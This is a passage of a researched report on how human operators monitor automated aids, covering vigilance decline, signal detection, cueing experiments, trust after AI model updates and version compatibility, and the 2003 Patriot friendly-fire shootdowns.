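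Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, and published the results in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second, and had to report when it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one step in 100. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

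*Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) describes a two-hour watch in which detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. A break after the first half-hour restored it completely. Another group, who also had to listen for a telephone message, did worse overall but improved sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, because warning a different group to be especially alert at a certain time had no effect.

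Later researchers found the same early decline in many other tasks. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signals did not move, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. But Teichner considered the data weak. Most participants had little practice and served for only one or two sessions, so they were not much like experienced operators.

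The smooth curve is also an average. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow it closely, so relieving every operator after 30 minutes would suit some people better than others.

### Exhaustion or boredom?

Psychologists have two main explanations for the vigilance decrement. In the overload account, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the person can replace them. In the underload account, the work is so dull that attention drifts to other thoughts.

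Researchers have found steeper declines when the task is harder or the person is short of sleep, which supports the overload explanation. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009) also report physiological evidence in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*. Their laboratory used ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed through the main arteries on each side of the brain. During a 30-minute task in which people judged the lengths of lines, blood flow and detection declined together. Blood flow stayed steady in people who looked at the same display with nothing to detect, so watching a screen alone did not cause the decline.

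Detection can fall without a drop in blood flow, as it did in a 12-minute version of a vigilance task. Warm and colleagues suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for a change in blood flow to appear. Even in the longer task, the decline could mean that people had run out of resources or that they were putting in less effort.

Breaks offer another way to compare the accounts. If monotony were the whole problem, a change of task should help about as much as a rest. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared a complete rest with other interruptions, including a switch to a different vigilance task, and found that the complete rest helped most. This favours the overload account, although a second vigilance task may be just as boring as the first.

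Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence for underload from studies in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do. People also report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging. In several experiments from the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout.

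Extra work does not always help. In the flight simulation described earlier, people became much worse at monitoring automation when they also had to steer and manage fuel. These results may differ because performance declines least at a moderate workload. A recent study found a decline under low and high workloads but not under an intermediate one, though the finding has not always replicated. The idea is also hard to disprove unless researchers define "moderate" in advance, because they could otherwise attribute any decline to too much or too little work.

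A third explanation, the resource-control account, is that people's mental resources stay constant but their ability to keep those resources on the task weakens. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) reviewed 75 years of research and concluded that no single explanation will cover every case.

How a cue should affect operators depends on why their attention declines during a long watch. If they are exhausted, a reliable cue should help by letting them rest until it sounds, but if they are bored, it could make the time between alerts even duller.

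### Failing to see a target and declining to report it

Detections can fall because operators are seeing less or because they have become less willing to report something doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two by using both the hit rate (the share of targets the operator reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless objects the operator reports).

The theory assumes that each object gives the operator an impression of some strength. Targets give stronger impressions on average, but the two overlap, and the operator reports anything above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the operator can tell targets from harmless objects. The criterion, c, measures how strict the threshold is:

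d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and −1.28 for 10 per cent. A criterion of 0 favours neither answer, and a positive one means the operator leans towards not reporting.

Suppose an operator starts a watch with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms, and hits later fall to 75 per cent. What this means depends on the false alarms:

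| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if false alarms also fall | 75% | 4% | 2.43 | 0.54 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

If false alarms fall to 4 per cent, the operator can still tell targets from harmless objects almost as well as before but has become much less willing to report. If false alarms stay at 10 per cent, the operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, has clearly fallen.

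A stricter criterion can be reasonable when targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 objects are targets, the operator at the start of the watch would report 90 targets and 990 harmless objects. With the stricter criterion, the operator would report 75 targets and 396 harmless objects, which is 15 more misses but 594 fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and a unit searching for missiles would probably not accept the extra misses.

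#### Which one declines?

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when one team attributed it to a stricter criterion and another to lower sensitivity. In 1979 Parasuraman found that the criterion became stricter in all his conditions, but that sensitivity fell only when sounds came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in most of the 138 experimental conditions they examined.

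Some of that loss may be an artefact of very low false-alarm rates. Suppose an operator's hits fall from 90 to 75 per cent while the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. Sensitivity stays at about 4.4, and only the criterion changes. But in a sample of 200 harmless tracks, researchers would probably record no false alarms either time, so they could mistake the fall in hits for a loss of sensitivity.

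In 2016 Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. For one group, they added the names of other animals to tempt people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted every word. When they compared the targets with only these added names, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not decline.

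People may also briefly stop paying attention altogether. During such a lapse they miss even an obvious target, whatever their threshold for reporting one. In a 2021 study, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals and found a stricter threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data and found evidence of lapses but not of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

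A commander could deal with an overly strict criterion by telling operators to report doubtful contacts. This instruction would do little for lapses in attention, which require breaks or cues that bring operators back to the screen.

### Rare targets

Operators detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows contained a larger disc, depending on the group. Hits and false alarms were both higher in the groups that saw more targets, so those groups were more willing to report one.

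Changing expectations could also explain part of the decline during a watch. People often begin by overestimating how common targets are, then report them less often as they learn the true rate. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. Researchers often give participants a short practice with frequent targets before a session with few, which would encourage this adjustment.

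In several studies cited by National Academies Press, people who trained with frequent targets later performed better than those who trained with rare ones, however often targets appeared in the test. This suggests that training with extra targets could help operators, but it might also lead them to raise more false alarms.

An aid makes this problem worse by leaving so few targets for the operator to find alone. Suppose that one object in 100 is a target and the aid never marks a harmless object:

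| Share of targets the aid marks | Targets among the unmarked objects |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 in 100 |
| 80% | About 1 in 500 |
| 95% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Operators with the best of these aids could reasonably conclude that an unmarked object is harmless. They would nearly always be right, but would have little chance of noticing when they were wrong. These rates are also far below the 2 per cent that Baddeley and Colquhoun tested, so their experiment cannot show how many such targets people would find.

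### Hitchcock's cueing experiments

In a 1999 experiment, Edward Hitchcock and colleagues had participants watch a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Detection stayed stable for people who received reliable cues and declined considerably for those who did not.

Their 2003 experiment, which Warm and colleagues describe in detail, varied the reliability of the cues. Participants watched a display for 40 minutes. A new image appeared every two seconds and stayed on screen for 0.3 seconds. In the three cued groups, a recorded voice said "look" to signal that a collision course would appear within the next five images, or ten seconds. The cues were 100, 80 or 40 per cent reliable, depending on the group, and participants knew how reliable theirs were. A fourth group had no cues but heard the same voice acknowledge each response, so that they also had sound to listen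 to.

At first, all four groups detected similar shares of the targets. Detection then remained stable in the group with perfectly reliable cues and declined in the others. By the end, the group with perfect cues was clearly the best, followed by the groups with 80 per cent reliable cues, 40 per cent reliable cues and no cues. Hitchcock (2000) reports in *Effects of Signal Salience and Cueing on Cerebral Blood Flow Velocity* that perfect cues prevented the decline whether the aircraft stood out clearly or were very faint.

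Hitchcock and colleagues explain this with the overload account. An operator with perfect cues needs to watch only after hearing one. If ten targets appear in 40 minutes, the operator watches closely for 100 seconds instead of 2,400. Imperfect cues save less effort because the operator has to keep watching in case a target arrives unannounced.

The blood-flow measurements partly support this explanation. When the aircraft were faint, blood flow on the right side of the brain declined least with perfect cues and most without cues, in the same order as detection. When the aircraft were easy to see, cueing made no difference to blood flow, although perfect cues still kept detection stable.

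The decline with imperfect cues has two possible explanations. Participants may have kept watching the whole display and gradually tired, or they may have learned to wait for the voice. Tiredness should reduce detection of both cued and uncued targets, while waiting for the voice should mainly reduce detection of uncued ones. Warm and colleagues report only one detection score for each group, so we can't tell which explanation is right. They also don't report false alarms for this experiment, so part of the benefit of cueing could be that participants were more willing to report a target after hearing "look".

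### Targets the aid does not mark

Real aids miss some targets, and an operator who watches only after a cue will miss them too. This is the most important practical problem with cueing, and it does not arise when cues are perfect, because every target is cued.

An overall detection score can hide a drop in detection of the targets an aid fails to mark. Suppose an operator working alone finds 75 per cent of all targets. With an aid that marks 80 per cent of them, the operator finds 95 per cent of the marked targets and 20 per cent of the unmarked ones. The total rises to 80 per cent, even though detection of unmarked targets has fallen from 75 to 20 per cent. An enemy who learned what the aid tends to miss could exploit that drop.

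The two air traffic control experiments described earlier gave different results on whether this happens. Thackray and Touchstone's participants, who knew that backing up the aid was part of their job, caught almost as many of the events it missed as people working without an aid did. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did worse with an aid that missed a conflict than with no aid.

The kind of cue may also matter. The voice cue in Hitchcock's study told people when to look but not where. An AI system that draws boxes around objects in drone video also tells the operator where to look, which could draw attention away from the rest of the picture. A National Academies Press publication cites experiments in which people concentrated on the parts of a display where signals were most likely. Concentrating on the boxed areas is efficient if the aid's misses are rare and harmless, but dangerous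 if the aid consistently overlooks one kind of target.

### Laboratory sessions and real watches

Hitchcock's experiment lasted 40 minutes, a sixth of a four-hour naval watch. A team that included Catherine Neubauer and Joel Warm also used a 40-minute session to simulate controlling remotely piloted aircraft without cues, and again found that detection declined. Since most of the vigilance decrement appears within about 35 minutes, sessions of this length can measure the initial decline, but not whether perfect cues would still protect attention in the fourth hour, when the operator may also be tired, hungry or bored with waiting for the next alert.

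Some researchers doubt that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters create it by imposing dull tasks on people who have no reason to care about them. One study of mammogram readers, whose mistakes have serious consequences, found no decline in their sensitivity over time. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in military monitoring, so high stakes do not always prevent them.

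### One watch or many

The vigilance decrement develops within a single watch, whereas complacency can build up over many watches, as an operator learns that objects the aid leaves unmarked are nearly always harmless. A half-hour break fully restored detection on Mackworth's clock test, but there is no obvious reason why a break would undo six months of experience with an aid.

A single short session, such as the one in the 1996 study with one automation failure, cannot easily separate the two. It is easier if researchers measure the same operators at different times in a watch and again months later. These invented figures show the share of unmarked targets that a crew finds:

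| | First half-hour of the watch | Fourth hour of the watch |
|---|---|---|
| First week with the aid | 80% | 65% |
| Sixth month with the aid | 60% | 45% |

Detection falls by 15 percentage points during a watch in both periods, which is consistent with a vigilance decrement. It is also 20 points lower after six months, even at the start of a watch, when the crew is fresh. Complacency could explain this second fall, but so could rarer targets or a stricter criterion for reporting them. Comparison with a similar crew working without the aid would help rule out changes in the targets, and false-alarm rates would show whether the operators had become less willing to report. Practice could also hide complacency by making the crew better at the task, so even a steady detection rate would not prove that they were still checking as carefully.

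## What happens to trust when the aid is updated or retrained?

An update can make an aid more accurate while making its operators worse at catching its errors, because they still check where the old version used to fail. Users also find it hard to notice an update or tell whether it helped. In one experiment, people kept distrusting an aid as it improved, but two later experiments with almost the same task did not reproduce the result.

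### Experience with the old version

When an unchanged aid fails and then works properly, every correct label is evidence about the same aid. After an update, the operator's trust and checking habits are still based on the old version, and the screen may look exactly as it did before.

Engineers often retrain an aid because the cases it handles no longer resemble the data it learned from, as might happen when an opponent introduces a new drone. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that small changes to the training data, or even to their order, can substantially alter how a model behaves. The newest version is therefore not always right when it disagrees with the previous one. Users may also be unable to tell why the two versions give different answers to the same input, which Hatherley calls "update opacity". This problem should be worst for people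 who know the old version well and are confident about when to follow it.

The Beta model can illustrate how strongly trust could carry over after an update. Suppose the model weights successes and failures equally, and an operator has seen 950 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, so trust is 0.95. An update then lowers the aid's reliability to 80 per cent. If the operator carries over all of that experience, trust is still about 0.93 after a watch of 200 tracks, 40 of them mislabelled. A newcomer who started with a = 8 and b = 2 would have a trust of 0.80 after the same watch. Trust would rise just as slowly if the operator had long experience of a poor version and the update improved it.

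After each update, operators also have to start again in gathering the evidence that could justify checking less. In the earlier example, they needed about 1,500 correct labels in a row. If an operator stands one watch a day with 200 tracks, and a new version arrives every week, the operator sees only 1,400 labels from each version.

### An aid that starts badly and improves

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which trust kept falling as the aid got better. Participants played geologists who had to decide whether a picture of blue and orange squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer before each picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for 53 people and fell from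 100 to 50 per cent for another 45. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials.

Trust in the improving aid declined steadily and did not recover even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. Trust in the deteriorating aid began high and fell after a delay. In both groups, participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability, so those losing trust in the improving aid were probably still using some of its advice.

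In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an aid only when it is already reasonably reliable.

The researchers suggest that the early advice may have been so poor that people in the first experiment stopped considering it, or formed a distrust that lasted even when they thought the aid was doing well. In a Dalhousie University article, the team adds that participants never learned which answers were right. Anyone who had stopped assessing the aid's advice would not have known it was improving. Alternatively, people may have been unable to perceive the change at all, but this fits less well with the other group's reaction to falling reliability.

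*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* offers another reason why distrust might persist. People who believe an aid is erratic already expect it to be right some of the time, so a good recommendation does not contradict their belief, whereas a single bad one contradicts the belief that an aid is accurate.

Without feedback, participants could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with their own impression of the picture. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone would agree with a coin-tossing aid on half of the trials and with a perfect aid on 80 per cent of them, so even the perfect aid would seem to be wrong one time in five. This could explain why trust recovered poorly, but not why it kept falling, since the aid would still have seemed better than before.

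In the first block, people trusted the 70 per cent reliable aid less than people in the other experiment trusted an aid that was no better than chance. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the quality of the early advice may not be the only reason their trust later diverged.

#### Two follow-up experiments

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people for an answer before and after showing them the aid's advice. They measured reliance directly, as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. Among the 80 people analysed, trust did not change significantly in either the group whose aid improved or the group whose aid got worse. Reliance tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference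 between them was.

People could have relied on the aid more when it was more reliable without noticing that its reliability had changed. A reliable aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, which is probably when they are least sure of their answer and most willing to switch.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) then tested another 80 people and told them the right answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow the aid's reliability, so a lack of feedback cannot be the whole reason for the mismatch. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, which suggests that first impressions matter, although the two groups' trust did not differ in the 2024 follow-up.

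The evidence for the steady fall in trust thus comes from one group of 53 people. Trust may also depend on which cases people see. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of clinicians, mostly nurses, found that trust in an AI's recommendations fell over one series of cases but stayed fairly steady over another.

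None of these experiments included an update. Rittenberg and colleagues told participants that they were moving to a new location where soil or weather might affect the aid, not that engineers had improved it. News of a new version might have given people a reason to reconsider their trust in the aid. Judging colours for a small bonus is also very different from doing a job in which a wrong answer can kill someone.

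### Compatibility between versions

Average reliability can hide the changes that matter most to an experienced operator. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, therefore proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what the old version did correctly:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose engineers run both versions of an aid on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 900 right:

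| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5 per cent, which is close to what chance would produce. If the new version's 100 errors fell at random, 80 would be among the old version's 800 successes, and compatibility would be 90 per cent. The lowest possible figure is 87.5 per cent, which would occur if all 100 errors were among those successes.

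The 60 new errors lie where operators have learned not to check. How much harm this does depends on how well an operator knew the old version. The following two operators each check 200 cases, and every check reveals an error if there is one:

| Which cases the operator checks | Errors missed with the old version | Errors missed with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 that the old version got wrong | 0 | 60 |
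| One in five, at random | 160 | 80 |

The update halves the number of errors missed by the operator who knew nothing about the aid's weaknesses, but raises it from zero to 60 for the operator who knew them perfectly. Real operators fall between the two. They can learn where an aid fails only if its errors follow a pattern they can recognise, such as trouble with slow, low-flying helicopters.

Bansal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people worked with an AI on CAJA, a platform for studying human-AI teams, and the AI changed at cycle 75. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that the team's performance fell when the update contradicted what users had learned about the AI. Hatherley says performance eventually returned to its earlier level as users learned the new pattern. The most dangerous time would therefore be just after an update, and it could last for months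 in a job with few errors to learn from.

#### The cost of compatibility

Bansal and colleagues found that current learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed training that penalises new errors, meaning errors on cases the old version got right. This improves compatibility but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

In the example, engineers might choose a more cautious update that gets 880 cases right and makes only 10 new errors. Compatibility would then be 98.8 per cent. The operator who knew the old version perfectly would miss 10 errors instead of 60, but the one who checks at random would miss 96 instead of 80. A unit of veterans might therefore do better with the cautious update, and a unit of recruits with the more accurate one.

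Operators also differ in what they have seen of the old version. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes simulations that tailored updates to individual users. In one dataset, choosing the best version for each of six groups of simulated users improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 4 to 60 per cent. Such tailoring would be hard to apply to an air-defence crew, because its members need to see the same label on the same track.

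The compatibility score gives every error the same weight, so it treats 60 airliners labelled as missiles the same as 60 harmless mix-ups between two kinds of friendly aircraft. Calculating the score also requires knowing the right answers. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, for which doctors have no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test. A unit in the field has a similar problem with tracks that it never identifies.

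### Can users tell what an update has changed?

Operators could protect themselves by checking more after an update, but only if they know about it. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) reports an online experiment with a facial-recognition tool for identifying people in historical photographs, and a diary study of the tool in real use. Users had difficulty noticing when the underlying model changed, although the changes affected their behaviour and performance.

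People can also react to a change that makes no difference to the advice. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes experiments in which an update changed the AI's explanations but not its recommendations. Participants noticed the new explanations, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people took the AI's advice. In a task about loans, which most people know something about, stated trust rose when the new explanations fitted what participants already believed and fell when they did not. A change in trust ratings after an update is therefore weak evidence that the aid has become better or worse.

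Telling people about an update may make them too confident in it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite research by Pareek and colleagues in which just announcing an update helped repair trust after failures. If the update has not fixed the fault, that trust is as unfounded as the trust that false assurances restored in the delivery-robot experiment.

Solomon and colleagues asked 280 people to correct a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the agent switched to the available version that best matched the person's corrections. Three groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them, while a fourth group simply got the new version. In the fourth group, the update improved the agent's average score across 18 grids only 65 per cent of the time, even though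 each update followed the user's corrections.

When an update had failed to improve the agent overall, the demonstrations people watched before choosing between versions greatly affected their choice. Of those who watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected, 42.0 per cent made the right choice, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 72.7 per cent of those who watched them on a grid where the two versions' scores differed most. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

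The low figure is understandable, because the update may have fixed the problem people had pointed out. A replay might reassure a crew in the same way, by showing the new version correctly labeling the airliner that the old one got wrong. The replay shows that engineers have fixed a known error, but it doesn't show any of the 60 new ones. Showing the crew examples of those would be more useful.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing grid because they had an exact score for every version. Engineers with correctly labelled tracks could do something similar by listing the cases on which the two versions disagree. Hatherley suggests a simpler "update card" that describes changes in a model's performance, limitations and biases, but warns that these might be impractical for an aid that changes every other day. The descriptions may also be too general to help with a particular case,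 and reading them adds to the operator's work.

### Does distrust spread from one unit to another?

Operators often supervise several copies of an aid, so a failure by one may affect their trust in the rest. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested it on 13 experienced fighter pilots, active and retired, in a realistic cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*).

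Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones. The pilots had to watch the drones for errors, report anything unusual and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable, which increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. Lyons and colleagues also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, because this might help pilots judge each one separately, but it made no apparent difference.

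This is encouraging, since earlier evidence for the pull-down effect came from laboratory tasks without professional operators. But the experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication.

Pilots are also sometimes right to let distrust of one drone spread to the others. A damaged sensor on one drone is no reason to doubt the other three, but if all four run the same faulty software, the others will probably make the same error in the same conditions. Pilots therefore need to know why a drone failed as well as which one it was.

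Retraining can make an aid's reliability harder to judge. Hatherley notes that copies of a model at different sites will come to behave differently if engineers retrain each on local data. An operator who transfers from one air-defence battery to another could then find that an aid with the same name and screen fails on different tracks. For that operator, the transfer has the same effect as an update.

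### Retesting operators after retraining

Defence testers have begun to plan for systems that change after they enter service. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report sponsored by the Pentagon's operational test office, has a part on weapon systems "built to change over time". Its eleven topics include digital twins, which are computer models of real systems, a guide to good practice in testing AI, and ways of scoring models. Judging by their titles, the topics concern the technology and how to test it, and none is specifically about retesting the people who use a system after engineers retrain it.

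Testers can measure a new version's accuracy and compatibility by replaying recorded cases without operators. To find out whether a crew will catch the new errors, they have to show those errors to people who are used to the old version. They could give the same cases to equally skilled operators who have never used the old version. If the experienced crew misses more of the new errors, trust carried over from the old version is a likely reason. The test should also include errors that both versions make. If the experienced crew does worse on those too, a general difference in skill or caution between the groups is the more likely cause.

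## What do military accidents and wartime cases show?

Military cases show that trained people can act on an aid's mistake when lives are at stake, even after colleagues have warned about that kind of mistake. In the best-known example, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Commanders then restricted how crews could use it, and similar restrictions were still in force 14 years later. Software was also involved in two cases from 2026, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship and the bombing of an Iranian school, but there is little public evidence of how much anyone trusted it.

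### Patriot before 2003

Much of what is known about Patriot's history comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s. He warned the Army about its risks in 1992, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the official British inquiry into the first shootdown supports several of his points.

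Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Studies done before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software coped badly with ambiguous cases. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

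Crews used Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step. The Army considered the result a success, though Hawley declines to judge how well Patriot performed against the Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified. Hawley believes the Army's self-congratulation led to complacency, and then to unjustified trust in automatic mode. In the following years the Army reduced crews' training and experience, although similar incidents occurred in operational tests.

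If Hawley is right about the incidents in testing, the Army saw this kind of error before the 2003 war and did not act on it.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun descending towards its base when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On the screen it seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, sent the coded radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, received no reply and fired.

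According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. If the crew had waited before firing, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

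This is the strongest official evidence about trust in the case, but it concerns the training, not what this crew believed. The crew had also sent the aircraft an identification signal and received no reply, for reasons they could not see. The Tornado's equipment for answering the signal had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of signal that might have identified the aircraft. The lack of a reply therefore seemed to confirm that the track was hostile.

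Firing was a commission error, because the crew followed a wrong classification. The crew were less clearly complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, because they had complied with their rules of engagement.

The inquiry also found several other causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world and not just those Iraq had.
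- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- The published route back to the base did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. A less trusting crew might also have fired, given the same screen, the same silence and one minute to decide.

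The general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and saw the problem partly as one of vigilance. Hawley took the remark to mean that an operator who has only been monitoring has to work out the whole situation in the minute when a decision is due. His reading explains the Tornado shootdown better than the vigilance decrement does, since the crew noticed the track and responded to it.

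### How commanders reacted

After the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before the system could fire. The change affected what happened when Patriot classified a track as a threat:

| Mode | Launchers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it |
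| Automatic | Ready | Patriot fires unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | Patriot cannot fire until someone makes a launcher ready, and then fires unless an operator stops it |

Like the spacecraft participants who had seen an early failure, the commanders checked more but kept using the aid. Their extra check worked only if everyone remembered that making a launcher ready now amounted to an order to fire.

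On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* and died instantly (The Register, 2004).

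An Army board of inquiry decided that the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both incidents did what they had learned in training.

Too much trust in the aid does not fully explain the second shootdown. The officer apparently did not intend to fire yet, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. The pilots in the simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens made a similar mistake when they acted as if their autopilot were in a different mode. The commanders' precaution was a reasonable response to the first failure, but it also made the officer's mistake possible.

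The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, responded much more severely to the second shootdown, barring the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more to shoot down. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

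This is not really comparable to the two-hour recovery in the spacecraft experiment, though it looks much slower, because a rule stays in force until someone changes it, even if everyone's trust has recovered. The rule also limits the evidence that could justify changing it, because people have few chances to see whether a system fires correctly if it rarely fires.

This evidence concerns what commanders did. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the crews' trust before and after these incidents, so we don't know whether it fell sharply or whether operators checked tracks more carefully in the days between the shootdowns.

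The Army later changed its training, and trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reports that training is not much longer than before and that operators still move to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Crews accepted that Patriot could be wrong but did not have enough skill to recognise when it was.

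### What one accident can prove

The Tornado case is a single accident, but it shows that a wrong classification can get past a crew who check it, if the check is unreliable and they have little time. It also shows that having a person at the controls is not a sufficient safeguard. Hawley complains that decision-makers count a "warm body" at the console as human control, and argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. Witnesses at a congressional hearing made a related point about AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

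An accident cannot show how common the failure is. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent of the engagements, but it is a poor guide to the risk to any one friendly flight, because most flights never led to an engagement. To judge how well crews checked Patriot's classifications, one would need to know how often it misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held their fire.

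Such successes rarely become public. One exception is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who call for human control of nuclear weapons have someone like Petrov in mind. His case shows that an operator can resist a false alarm, but it doesn't show that most would.

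An accident also cannot show that long reliable use caused it. If nine crews in ten trust their system strongly, about nine accidents in ten will involve a trusting crew even if trust has no effect on them. Studying more accidents does not remove this problem. *Patriot Wars* covers one system, while *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence, also discusses three airliner shootdowns. Comparing accidents can reveal recurring weaknesses, but it leaves out the crews who avoided one.

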